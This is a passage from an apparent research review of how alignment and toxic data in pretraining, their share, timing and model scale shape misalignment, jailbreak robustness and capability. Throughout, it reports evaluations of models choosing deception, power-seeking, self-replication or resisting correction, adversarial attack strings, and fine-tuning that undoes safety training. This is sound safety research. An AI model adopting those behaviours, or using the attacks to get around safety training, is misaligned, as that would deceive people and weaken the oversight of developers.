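Percentage points are an awkward unit for a forecast. Filtering alone lowered the main-set rate by 14 points, and alignment documents alone lowered it by 36, so adding the two effects to forecast the result of using both would give a rate below zero.

Odds, the probability of a misaligned choice divided by the probability of the aligned choice, avoid this problem. On the main set, filtering multiplied the odds by about 0.55 and alignment documents multiplied them by about 0.13. If the two effects were independent, both together would multiply the odds by about 0.07, giving a misalignment rate of 5.3%, compared with the measured 4.2%. The same calculation for the held-out set gives 2.6%, compared with the measured 4.0%. These predictions come from the published rates and were not part of the study. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the results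 suggest that a forecast should predict the change in the odds and then convert it to a rate.

### What it cost

After post-training, the average score across seven capability benchmarks was 49% for the unfiltered model and 45% for the model with alignment documents throughout. Most of the loss came from three tests: easy science questions (85% to 74%), physical common sense (66% to 55%) and school mathematics (35% to 30%). The score for following instructions did not change.

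The aligned content may not be responsible for the lower scores. The model trained with misalignment documents averaged 46%, and it scored even lower than the aligned model on physical common sense, at 54%. When the researchers added alignment documents to the filtered corpus, the score on that test stayed at 66% but the mathematics score fell to 24%. This erratic pattern looks more like variation between runs, or a general effect of changing the training mix, than a consistent loss of capability caused by alignment data. Tice and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat the runs and check.

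### One share and many possible curves

The main comparison measures the misalignment rate at two shares of alignment data, 0% and 1%, and many curves can pass through two points. The table below shows three invented examples. In the first, the log-odds of misalignment fall linearly as the share rises. In the second, most of the benefit comes early, because each additional 0.1% of the corpus devoted to alignment data cuts the remaining removable misalignment by about 63%. In the third, the documents have no effect until they exceed 0.5% of the corpus, and then they have their full effect.

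| Share of alignment documents | Steady fall in log odds | Early saturation | Threshold at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 22% | 45% |
| 0.3% | 30% | 11% | 45% |
| 1% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 3% | 0.1% | 9% | 9% |

A developer who could make alignment data only 0.1% of pretraining data would expect an improvement of 5, 23 or 0 points, depending on which curve is right. The experiment can't rule out any of the three curves.

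Tice and colleagues tested their models after every 2,000 steps of midtraining, or about 8.4 billion tokens. Each interval contained about 84 million synthetic tokens, or some 42 documents per main-set question. The misalignment rate usually reached its final level fairly early in midtraining, which they took as some evidence that much less data would have been enough. That would favour the curve that saturates early.

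However, a point partway through a run is a poor substitute for a separate run with less data. The learning rate fell to zero over the course of midtraining, so each later document had less influence. The models were also getting used to multiple-choice questions during the same steps. In addition, the misalignment rate of the model trained on misalignment documents throughout dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps, even though those documents made up the same share of its training text as before. The researchers had no clear explanation for this drop, and whatever caused it could have affected the other curves too.

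Models that saw alignment documents only in midtraining received about a tenth as many and ended with a main-set rate of 6%. A small number of documents can evidently have a large effect, but those runs changed the documents' placement as well as their number.

### More tokens with less effect

Tice and colleagues also compared kinds of alignment data in midtraining, using the filtered corpus. One alternative to the scenario documents, which had roughly 500 million tokens, was a collection of 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn. This collection had about 881 million tokens. Another alternative was a set of 28,872 stories, totalling 346 million tokens, about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. At test time, the researchers told the model it was that character.

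Both kinds of fiction did much worse than the scenario documents, even though the rewritten classics had the most tokens, so the number of tokens doesn't determine the improvement. Tice and colleagues suggest that most of the text in a novel describes plot and scenery, and little of it concerns how an AI behaves. A 6.9-billion-parameter model may also be unable to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision. Or the scenario documents may have done better mainly because they resemble the test. If so, part of the 36-point improvement reflects how well the documents match the questions, and the improvement would be smaller on a test from a different source.

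### A full series of shares, for toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the training text, in steps of 5 percentage points, with two runs at each share. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

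In base models, toxicity rose with the share of toxic text up to 20%. On one set of prompts, ToxiGen, the score rose from 41.4 with no toxic text to 49.5 with 10%.

The relationship changed after further training. The table gives toxicity scores after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. RealToxicityPrompts is a second set of prompts.

| Share of toxic text | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Preference training, ToxiGen | Preference training, RealToxicityPrompts |
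|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

All three columns fall and then rise. The researchers found the same U shape when they left the model's parameters unchanged and steered it as it wrote, by shifting some of its internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. With the weakest steering, the ToxiGen score was 36.3 for the model trained only on clean text and 16.3 for the model trained with 10% toxic text. Stronger steering lowered the second model's score to 2.6, but also made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23.

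Li and colleagues explain the benefit by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has separate internal directions, so some concepts have to overlap. They call this overlap entanglement and measure it as the largest absolute cosine similarity between one concept's direction and any other's. It ranges from 0, when the direction is perpendicular to all the others, to 1, when it is the same as another or exactly opposite to it. In a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a rare concept was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell as its share of the data grew.

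A model that has seen very little toxic text may therefore represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity would damage those concepts too. Consistent with this, simple classifiers that used the internal activity of the 1-billion-parameter models were slightly better at recognising toxic text when the model had trained on 25% toxic posts. This accounts for the falling half of the U, but the researchers don't have a comparable explanation for why the scores rise again. They list the exact relationship between frequency and steerability as future work.

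The best share of toxic text is zero when behaviour is measured in the base models, but 10% to 15% when it is measured after preference training. Extrapolating from a short range of shares can also mislead badly. A straight line through the ToxiGen scores after preference training at shares of 0%, 5% and 10% predicts a score of about 16 at 20%, but the actual score was 29.3.

The series provides only limited evidence about alignment data. The amount of clean text stayed fixed, so adding toxic text raised its share, the number of exposures and the length of training together. The researchers describe 10% as a good value for their small models and small corpus, and recommend that developers find their own. Developers normally remove toxic text, so the results are most relevant to alignment data that includes bad examples. The scenario documents of Tice and colleagues include such examples,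 because the AI in them often considers the misaligned action and explains why it won't take it.

### Adding one kind of data after another

Maini and colleagues changed the kind of alignment data in steps. Their full set of interventions reduced the rate at which a 1.7-billion-parameter base model completed harmful prompts from 44% to 11%. To see what each kind of data contributed, they used a harder test, measuring the rate after safety training followed by unrelated fine-tuning on mathematics.

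The model trained on raw web text had a rate of 38.8%. Training only on the pages with the lowest harm score raised it to 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of mildly harmful pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding refusals based on the worst pages lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral education articles lowered it to 20.0%. Tags and the modified search lowered it further, to 8.4%.

Moral education produced the smallest of the three gains in the researchers' own figures, although they credit it with the largest. It gained 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for refusals and 10.2 for rewritten pages. Moral education was added last, when there was the least left to improve. In proportion to the rate before each step, the three reductions are nearly equal, at 20% for moral education, 25% for refusals and 23% for rewritten pages. Each step also added more alignment text, so the results can't be used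 to separate the benefit of a new kind of data from the benefit of a larger amount.

In one part of the study, the researchers varied how often the marker for unsafe content appeared in harmful passages. They inserted it at 3%, 5% or 10% of positions, and 5% gave the lowest rate. The best value was again in the middle, but these percentages are not the share of alignment data in the corpus.

### Safe text that teaches unsafe behaviour

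Filtering and rewriting may fail for the more basic reason that a model can work out harmful statements from safe ones. To isolate this effect, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens describing an artificial world of invented drugs and health outcomes. Text saying that a drug causes heart failure counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects. Text that starts from heart failure and names a drug to cause it counts as harmful, although it contains the same fact.

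When the researchers removed all the harmful statements, the models still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time under adversarial inputs and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. When they rewrote the statements as warnings instead, the rates were 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

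The paper's own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, keeps the side effects and inserts a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each passage. The model learns to judge text as it writes and to stop after an "unsafe" verdict. In the artificial world, this lowered the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on harmless questions.

The same researchers then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of real web text. A model trained to give verdicts in both pretraining and post-training caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for one trained to do so only in post-training. The first model's precision was slightly lower, at 95% compared with 98%. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it gave unsafe answers to 7% of harmful requests, while an ordinary safety-trained model and the published model of Maini and colleagues each did so for more than 75%.

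That comparison slightly favours the new method, because its prompts ended with a cue to begin a verdict and the other models had no equivalent help. Every model's harmful data also included a few examples from its earlier supervised fine-tuning. Without the cue and those examples, the new method's rate rose from 7% to 79.5%. Both 1.7-billion-parameter studies report large benefits, but a model that did well in one study's tests did badly in the other's, so a benefit measured on one test is weak evidence of a benefit on another.

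*Beyond Safe Data* tests different kinds of intervention but doesn't vary the amount of any one kind. A verdict follows every passage of up to about 100 words, and the researchers didn't compare this with, for instance, including verdicts in only a tenth of the documents.

### A few thousand documents about animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals* uses far less text. The researchers added a small set of parameters to Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that had already finished its training, and trained them on about 2,700 synthetic reports, memos and articles that linked AI assistants with concern for animals. They tested the model with 26 questions about situations such as moving a colony of urban foxes, and another language model graded each answer against up to 13 criteria.

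The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for one trained on questions and answers with similar content. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the gap reflects both format and quantity. The gap disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

A better test of the effect of content compared the animal documents with control documents about urban density, made by the same procedure. After further training on the same unrelated questions and answers, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the model trained on urban documents scored 44.8%. The 11-point difference is a fairer estimate of the effect of the subject matter, because the score also depends on the ability to answer questions at all. Ordinary instruction data that hardly mentioned animals raised the base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and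 20%.

Which model wrote the documents mattered nearly as much as their subject. The researchers gave the same template to three language models and trained on 1,000 documents from each. Documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, those from Claude Haiku 4.5 to 38.4%, and those from Grok-4-Fast to 37.3%. Each score comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

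The difference between 46.7% for 1,000 documents and 76.8% for about 2,700 doesn't isolate the effect of adding documents, because the first result started from the base model and the second from the version that could already follow instructions. These results also can't be used to estimate the effect of changing the share of alignment data, since the documents made up all of the text in that stage of training.

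### Whether a dose curve exists

The evidence about the effect of content is much stronger than the evidence about the effect of share. At the same 1% share, documents with opposite messages led to misalignment rates of 9% and 51%. Fiction did worse than scenario documents even with more tokens, and changing only the model that wrote the documents moved the animal score by 8 or 9 points. Any curve relating share to benefit would therefore apply to one collection of documents, and a developer who rewrote the collection would have to refit it.

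Only the toxic-text series tests more than three shares. It rises steadily in base models up to a share of 20% but is U-shaped after further training, so it supports a monotonic curve only for base models. The toxic-text results look smooth, but the shares tested are 5 percentage points apart, so they would not reveal a threshold between zero and about 1%, the entire range that Tice and colleagues covered in their main comparison. None of these studies trained models on the same alignment documents at several shares while keeping the placement fixed.

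## When in pretraining should alignment data appear?

The published experiments don't agree on the best time. Sam and colleagues found that starting partway through pretraining often gave the safest models. With a decoding method that relies on safety tags, though, starting immediately usually worked best. Tice and colleagues found that alignment documents changed base models most when they came last, but this advantage disappeared after post-training. Both studies changed the amount or concentration of alignment data along with its timing, so neither can show that timing caused the differences. A later experiment held the amount fixed and found that early data had a large advantage on some tests and none on others.

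### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of training

Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using interventions that Maini and colleagues had developed. Only one version of the interventions included tags on harmful passages. Each model trained only on safe text until the interventions began, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. A control model, labelled 100%, trained on safe text throughout, without the interventions.

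The researchers tested each model with two decoding methods. Standard decoding samples each token from the ten most likely ones. SafeBeam, Maini and colleagues' tag-based search, avoids continuations likely to lead to the marker for unsafe content. The paper plots attack success rates but gives no numbers, so the table lists only the starting points with the best results.

| Test | Standard decoding | Tag-based search |
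|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimised attack strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

For the third row, the paper's text favours 20%, while a figure caption lists 0% alongside 20%. The last row covers an attack in which an algorithm searches for a string of characters that makes the model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure". Against this attack, the tag-based search worked better with a delayed start, the reverse of its results on the other tests. A developer would therefore need to know both the decoding method and the likely attacks before choosing a starting point.

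Under standard decoding, the control was the least safe of the base models, so adding the interventions at any of the three points was safer than leaving them out, whatever explains the differences between starting points.

Starting early didn't harm general capability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the immediate start, 36.7% for the 20% start, 35.6% for the 60% start and 36.1% for the control. More than half of the gap between the immediate and 60% starts comes from one trivia test, on which they scored 12.7% and 5.8%. Under standard decoding, models with earlier starts also complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With the tag-based search, they refused slightly more of these requests, but a larger share of their answers were helpful.

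Sam and colleagues also examined how the models represented harmful text internally. They trained a linear classifier to tell 500 safe passages from 500 unsafe ones, using the final layer's activations at each passage's last token. The earlier the interventions had started, the better the classifier separated new passages. The improvement was slight without tags and larger with them. This fits the success of the tag-based search after an immediate start, because the search depends on the model linking the tag to harmful content. But the model whose interventions started immediately had also seen about two and a half times as many tagged passages as the one whose interventions started at 60%.

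The researchers suggest that safety data may work better under standard decoding once a model has learned general language and facts, because very early safety data could teach shallow rules. They did not test this explanation.

### Throughout training, in midtraining or at the very end

Tice and colleagues compared three placements of their synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs. One model was trained on them throughout pretraining and midtraining, and another only during midtraining, the last 50 billion tokens. A third finished midtraining without them, then was trained on 1 billion extra tokens, half from alignment documents and half from repeated midtraining text. The table gives misalignment rates on the main question set.

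| Placement | Base model | Post-trained | Post-trained, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment documents | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Final 1 billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

In base models, placing alignment documents later in pretraining gave lower misalignment. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout was 2 points less misaligned than the model trained on them last. That gap is too small to show which placement is better, since the standard errors across question formats are 1.5 and 0.7 points and each placement had only one training run. With the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the two models' misalignment rates were almost identical.

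The researchers repeated the comparison on a corpus with most text about AI filtered out, and tested every model with four system prompts. Placing the documents throughout training gave the lowest rate in seven of the eight combinations of corpus and prompt, on both the main and the held-out questions. The exception was the filtered corpus with no system prompt, where placing them in the final stage did better, at 11.9% against 15.6% on the main set. Midtraining alone was the worst of the three placements in all eight combinations on the main set. The combinations are not independent, because they come from only two trained models per placement, but they count against a simple rule that later or earlier is better.

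Placement mattered even more for documents about misaligned AIs. In base models, these documents raised the misalignment rate to 51% when they appeared throughout, 67% in midtraining only and 74% in the final stage. After post-training, the models with the two late placements still had higher rates (45% and 46%) than the model without synthetic documents (35%), but the model that had seen misalignment documents throughout had a lower rate (27%).

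Adding the documents only in the late stage takes 1 billion tokens of extra training on an existing model instead of a new run of 550 billion, so a developer can try several versions of them. After post-training, with no system prompt, this reduced misalignment by 19.7 points, about nine tenths of the 21.7-point reduction from including the documents throughout training.

### What changed along with the timing

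Sam and colleagues started the interventions 20% of the way through pretraining in one model, with 480 billion tokens left, and 60% of the way through in another, with 240 billion left. If the interventions made up the same share of the text once they began, these models were trained on 80% and 40% as much intervention data as the model that started immediately, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. The late starts in Korbak and colleagues' earlier experiment had the same problem.

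Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that more intervention data didn't consistently make models safer, and infer that timing matters too. Their results rule out the idea that more is always better, but not that an intermediate amount is best, as in the experiments on toxic text. Each starting point in the study corresponds to exactly one amount, so plotting safety against starting time also plots it against amount. A peak in safety at 40% to 80% of the full amount would look the same as a peak at a start of 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining.

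In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the density of the alignment data (its share of the text during the phase in which it appears) also changed. The next table compares the conditions in both studies. The amounts for Sam and colleagues are calculated from the starting times and shown relative to the amount from an immediate start.

| Study and placement | Amount of alignment data | Density while present |
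|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues, from 0% | 100% | Same in all three |
| Sam and colleagues, from 20% | 80% | Same in all three |
| Sam and colleagues, from 60% | 40% | Same in all three |
| Tice and colleagues, throughout | 5.5 billion tokens | 1% |
| Tice and colleagues, midtraining only | 0.5 billion tokens | 1% |
| Tice and colleagues, final stage | 0.5 billion tokens | 50% |

The midtraining and final-stage models saw the same amount of alignment data, so amount can't explain why the final stage did better. The learning rate probably doesn't explain it either, because it rose to the same peak and fell to zero in both stages. But alignment data was fifty times as dense in the final stage. At about 740 tokens per document, midtraining included roughly 56 alignment documents in each of about 12,000 updates. The final stage included about 2,800 in each of only about 240 updates. The final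 stage may have done better because it came last or because half of its text was alignment data.

The final-stage model also had 1 billion more training tokens than the model without alignment documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* avoids this difference by giving control models the same number of tokens of unrelated text.

One model was trained on alignment documents throughout, and another only in midtraining. Both received 0.5 billion alignment tokens in midtraining, but the first had also received 5 billion earlier. The earlier documents lowered the post-trained rate from 24.2% to 13.2%, even though they made the base model slightly worse. Early documents can therefore have a benefit that appears only after post-training. The comparison doesn't show that they had to come early, because another 5 billion tokens in midtraining might have worked just as well.

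Adding documents only in the final stage changed base models more than adding them throughout training, in both the aligned and the misaligned direction. The final stage used a tenth as many documents, so some combination of timing and density must explain its larger effect.

### The same data, early or late

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closer to isolating the effect of timing. They wrote a constitution of 35 principles for an AI assistant and had a language model use it to comment on about 51 million web documents. These first-person comments, or reflections, average 53 tokens each and total 2.7 billion tokens, about 0.55% of the corpus. The researchers chose every document that a classifier rated as harmful and an equal volume of harmless text, so that the assistant's voice would not appear only next to harmful content.

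The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model received the reflections throughout pretraining. Another received the same reflections only in the final phase, which normally covers the last tenth of training. For this second model, they reused the annotated documents as context but trained it only on the reflections within them, so both models learned from the same set of tokens. A third model received the reflections throughout and again at the end. They then fine-tuned all the models identically on 300,000 conversations, with answers written according to the same constitution.

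The model with early reflections did clearly better on questions about values than the model with late ones. In one test, models choose among four actions, only one of which follows the constitution. On the hardest questions, the model with early reflections scored about 14 percentage points higher. Another test uses two-choice dilemmas from an existing benchmark, in which some options involve deception, power-seeking or similar risks. The model with early reflections chose a risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the model with late ones. The model with late reflections did no better on this test than a model without reflections.

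The results differed for jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Late reflections gave as much protection as early ones or slightly more, and both gave more than ordinary pretraining. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure strengthens the refusals a model learns in post-training. The model that saw the reflections twice combined the advantages of the other two, but it also had twice the exposure. The best placement may therefore depend on whether the developer wants to change the model's choices between competing values or its refusals.

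Reflections were still more concentrated when they came late, with roughly 700 per update compared with 200 when they were spread out, as calculated from the published step counts. The learning rate stayed at its peak for most of training and then fell to zero over the final phase, so late reflections had on average about half the peak rate. Weighted by the learning rate, the early model learned from about 2.6 billion reflection tokens and the late one from about 1.4 billion. This could explain part of the early model's advantage on values, but the late model kept up on jailbreaks despite this lower exposure. The late model was also not short of training steps. Its late phase had almost three times as many updates as the phase it replaced, because the annotated documents took up more room in each batch.

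Each condition had only one training run, and the advantage on dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning answers matched the reflections in style and content. Even so, the result is better evidence that timing matters than either of the earlier studies provides, because a difference in the amount of alignment data can't explain it.

The result is hard to reconcile with Tice and colleagues' final stage, where far fewer late tokens cut the post-trained misalignment rate by about 20 points. One possible reason is that Tice and colleagues' data is closer to the test. Their documents show AIs making high-stakes choices much like those in the questions, while most reflections are brief remarks on ordinary web pages. Late data might be enough to teach behaviour that resembles the documents, while broader generalisation might need longer exposure. No experiment has compared the two kinds of data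 at both positions.

### Splitting a fixed amount between stages

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) varied when models saw a fixed amount of ordinary data, a collection of symbolic music. They put 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of it in pretraining and the rest in post-training. Each 135-million-parameter model went through the collection exactly once. They measured the loss on music after post-training, and again after fine-tuning the models on chemistry.

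Right after post-training, the loss was lowest when all the music had appeared in that stage. After the chemistry training, it was lowest when some of the music had appeared in pretraining. Tice and colleagues found a similar change: placing the data latest looked best in base models, but no longer did after more training. The placement that does best in a test immediately after the data appears can therefore be worse for the finished model.

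Feng and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified two-layer linear network. Suppose a skill depends on a feature that has strength β in the special data and is absent from general text. If the special data makes up a fraction α of pretraining, the feature's effective strength is αβ, and the network learns the feature only if this product exceeds a threshold. Later training on unrelated data then doesn't change the feature, because the feature plays no role in that data. Without early exposure, post-training has to adapt features that the network also uses for other things, and later training can overwrite them.

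If alignment data works the same way, a small early dose above the threshold could make the effects of later alignment training last longer. The theory doesn't include an estimate of that threshold for language models. It also doesn't support putting all the alignment data early, since splitting the data between early and later training worked better in the experiments. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by contrast, recommends adding specialised data as early in training as possible.

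### A comparison that would separate the causes

Timing, amount and density are difficult to separate because they are linked:

amount = density × length of the phase

A shorter phase delivers less data unless its density increases. An experiment can still separate the three by moving a phase of fixed length through the run, and by comparing phases of different lengths with the same midpoint. The table gives a hypothetical design for a run of 100 billion tokens.

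| Run | Alignment data appears in | Density | Alignment tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First 10 billion tokens | 1% | 0.1 billion |
| B | Middle 10 billion tokens | 1% | 0.1 billion |
| C | Last 10 billion tokens | 1% | 0.1 billion |
| D | Middle 10 billion tokens | 10% | 1 billion |
| E | All 100 billion tokens | 1% | 1 billion |

Runs A, B and C differ only in timing. Run E has ten times as much alignment data as run B, at the same density and average position. Run D is ten times as dense as run E, with the same amount of data and the same average position. A sixth run, with unrelated synthetic documents in place of the alignment data, would provide the baseline.

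The learning rate would have to stay constant across these phases. Otherwise, moving the data would also change how strongly the model learns from it. A developer whose production run lowers the learning rate would need to repeat A, B and C with that schedule. All the models would need the same post-training, with tests before and after it, because Tice and colleagues' ranking changed between the two. Repeating each run with different random starting values would show whether a gap of a few points is real.

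None of the three studies of alignment data includes a run like A, in which the data appears early and then stops, because every model that received the data early kept receiving it until the end of pretraining. The studies can show the benefit of adding early exposure to late exposure, but not whether the effects of early exposure last after the data stops.

These studies also provide little evidence about using a small run to choose the timing for a larger one. Sam and colleagues and Tice and colleagues each used only one model size. Minder and colleagues repeated their comparison at a second size, 1.7 billion parameters, but also cut the training text from 500 billion to 100 billion tokens.

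## Does the effect grow or shrink as models get larger?

The closest evidence comes from Minder and colleagues, who trained models on alignment data at two scales. The benefit on one test was about 2 percentage points at the smaller scale and about 18 at the larger. Other studies cover more model sizes but are less directly relevant, because they filter out knowledge, measure models without alignment data, or fine-tune finished models. Whether the effects in those studies grow or shrink with model size depends on the behaviour and the unit of measurement.

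### Percentage points and ratios

In a hypothetical example, a small model has a misalignment rate of 45% without alignment data and a large model has a rate of 20%. If alignment data cuts both rates by 80%, the rate falls by 36 percentage points in the small model but only 16 in the large one.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, track ratios instead. If the error under each of two conditions follows a power law in training compute F, their ratio does too:

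E_treated/E_baseline = γ × F^δ

Here γ sets the level of the ratio, and δ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If δ is negative, the treated error falls faster, so the treatment's relative effect grows with scale. With δ = −0.1, for example, the ratio falls by about a fifth for each tenfold increase in compute. The researchers mainly used the formula to compare kinds of test text, but a developer with runs at several scales could also use it to compare models trained with and without alignment data.

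### The same alignment data at two scales

Minder and colleagues ran their experiment with constitution-based reflections on 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, and again on 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. The table shows the approximate advantage, in percentage points, of models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining.

| Test and comparison | Smaller scale | Larger scale |
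|---|---|---|
| Risky choices in dilemmas, compared with no reflections | 2 | 18 |
| Risky choices in dilemmas, compared with late reflections | 4 | 19 |
| Hardest constitution questions, compared with late reflections | 7 | 14 |

On the full set of constitution questions, the advantage of early over late reflections stayed about the same. On jailbreaks, late reflections did as well as early ones or slightly better at both scales.

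The larger models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice first, while the other larger models ranked learning and creativity first. The smaller models all ranked values in much the same way, so a developer who had only those runs would probably have concluded that reflections protect against jailbreaks but hardly affect choices in dilemmas.

The comparison can't show that model size caused the change, because the number of training tokens also increased. Parameters increased by a factor of 1.8 and tokens by a factor of 5, so compute increased about ninefold. If the reflections kept the same share of the data, the model also saw five times as many of them. Two scales are also too few to choose a formula for extrapolation. Another ninefold increase in compute would raise the benefit on dilemmas to 34 points if it added the same 16 points, but to an impossible 162 points if it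 multiplied the benefit by the same factor.

The researchers compared versions of the reflections only at the smaller scale. Two alternatives, one that added reasons for refusal and one that moved the reflections to the end of each document, did better than the standard version on dilemmas but worse on the constitution questions. The standard version had the best overall balance. But its benefit on dilemmas was only about 2 points at that scale, so this ranking is a weak guide to which version would help most on dilemmas in a larger model.

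OpenAI tested alignment midtraining on a much larger model, but the result can't be added to this series as a third point because it comes from a separate experiment with different data.

### Filtering medical knowledge

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a longer series of models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each on roughly the amount of text that makes the best use of its compute. They tried to prevent the models from learning medicine, which they used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models of this size are too weak to show dangerous knowledge itself.

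A classifier marked the medical tokens in the corpus. One version of the method gave the model no training signal from predicting these tokens, though the model could still read them. Another version also replaced them with a placeholder. The researchers compared both with the usual practice of dropping whole documents.

Compute slowdown measures the effect of filtering by dividing the compute spent on the filtered model by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown grew with model size for every filtering method. In the largest models, it was about 30 for dropping documents and more than 7,000 for replacing tokens. At 20 training tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so the 1.8-billion-parameter model with replaced tokens predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters.

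The growth follows from a difference in slopes, because the loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute in the filtered models. Suppose the loss is k/C^p without filtering and m/C^q with it, where C is compute and q is smaller than p. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of the two amounts of compute gives

slowdown = (m/k)^(1/p) × C^(1 − q/p)

The slowdown is then a power law in compute. With invented exponents of p = 0.10 and q = 0.05, the slowdown would roughly triple for each tenfold increase in compute.

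Measuring the effect as compute slowdown makes it look large, because loss changes slowly with compute. If p were 0.10, a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss 1.4 times as high, and a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss 2.4 times as high. The effect also grows when measured as a loss ratio, but much less steeply.

Filtering had a larger initial effect on larger models, but it also took relatively less compute to reverse. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text until they caught up with unfiltered ones, and larger models needed less of this training as a proportion of their pretraining compute. Filtering was still harder to undo than RMU, a method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing RMU took a thirteenth as many tokens as undoing token replacement.

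In a series of models with up to 521 million parameters, filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training. This result supports starting early more strongly than Sam and colleagues' findings on safety interventions do.

Like adding alignment data, the filtering in this study changes pretraining, but it removes knowledge instead of teaching a disposition. It also affects much more text, since the document classifier alone flagged 18% of documents. The researchers measured the trend across model sizes only in loss. They tested answers to medical questions only in their largest models, because the smaller ones did too badly even without filtering. They expect similar results from filtering text that encourages misalignment, but didn't test this.

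Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the classifier misses, or from examples in the user's prompt.

### How risks change without alignment data

The benefit of alignment data can change with scale even if models trained with it always behave the same, because models trained without it may change. To measure how models without it change, Held and colleagues trained 255 models on ordinary text, 85 on each of three corpora, using between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations per model. At each compute budget, they tried several combinations of model size and training length and kept the best.

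They then took 154 existing sets of questions about AI risk, written by language models, grouped the questions into five clusters, and recorded the average probability each model gave to the risky answer. As compute grew, the models became more likely to endorse statements about self-improvement, gaining influence and copying themselves. There was no such rise for scheming or incorrigibility, which means resisting correction. The table gives the change in percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

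| Training corpus | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile (openly licensed text) | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM (filtered web pages) | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC (web pages and synthetic rewrites) | +0.02 | −0.39 |

If alignment data held every risk at the same low level at all scales, its benefit would therefore grow with model size for self-replication and stay flat or shrink slightly for incorrigibility. A single forecast for "misalignment" would hide this difference. The corpus also matters, because the first three risks rose faster in models trained mostly on web text.

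These changes are tiny, and even the steepest fall in the table is less than 1 point over the whole range of compute. Tice and colleagues' main runs on alignment data also used far more compute, about 2.3 × 10^22 operations each, which is more than 200 times as many as the largest of these models. A model that understands too little to weigh the options may shift by a fraction of a point and then change much faster once it is capable enough.

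Held and colleagues also tested model size and the amount of training text separately, measuring how much worse models predict regional varieties of English than American English. These gaps shifted when the models grew and the number of tokens stayed fixed, but hardly changed when only the number of tokens grew. If alignment data worked the same way, the change that Minder and colleagues saw would come mainly from the larger model, not the longer training. But dialects are a distant analogy for alignment data, and only runs that changed one factor at a time could show whether this is true.

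### The pull back towards pretraining

Fine-tuning a model on a small amount of new data can undo earlier safety training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models have a kind of elasticity that makes them resist moving away from their pretraining behaviour and return to it quickly when disturbed.

To test resistance, they fine-tuned base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved three checkpoints of each. They then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints to imitate the answers of earlier ones. The second direction gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes clear, such as 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 7B on general instructions, and sometimes negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for the same model on questions about common misconceptions.

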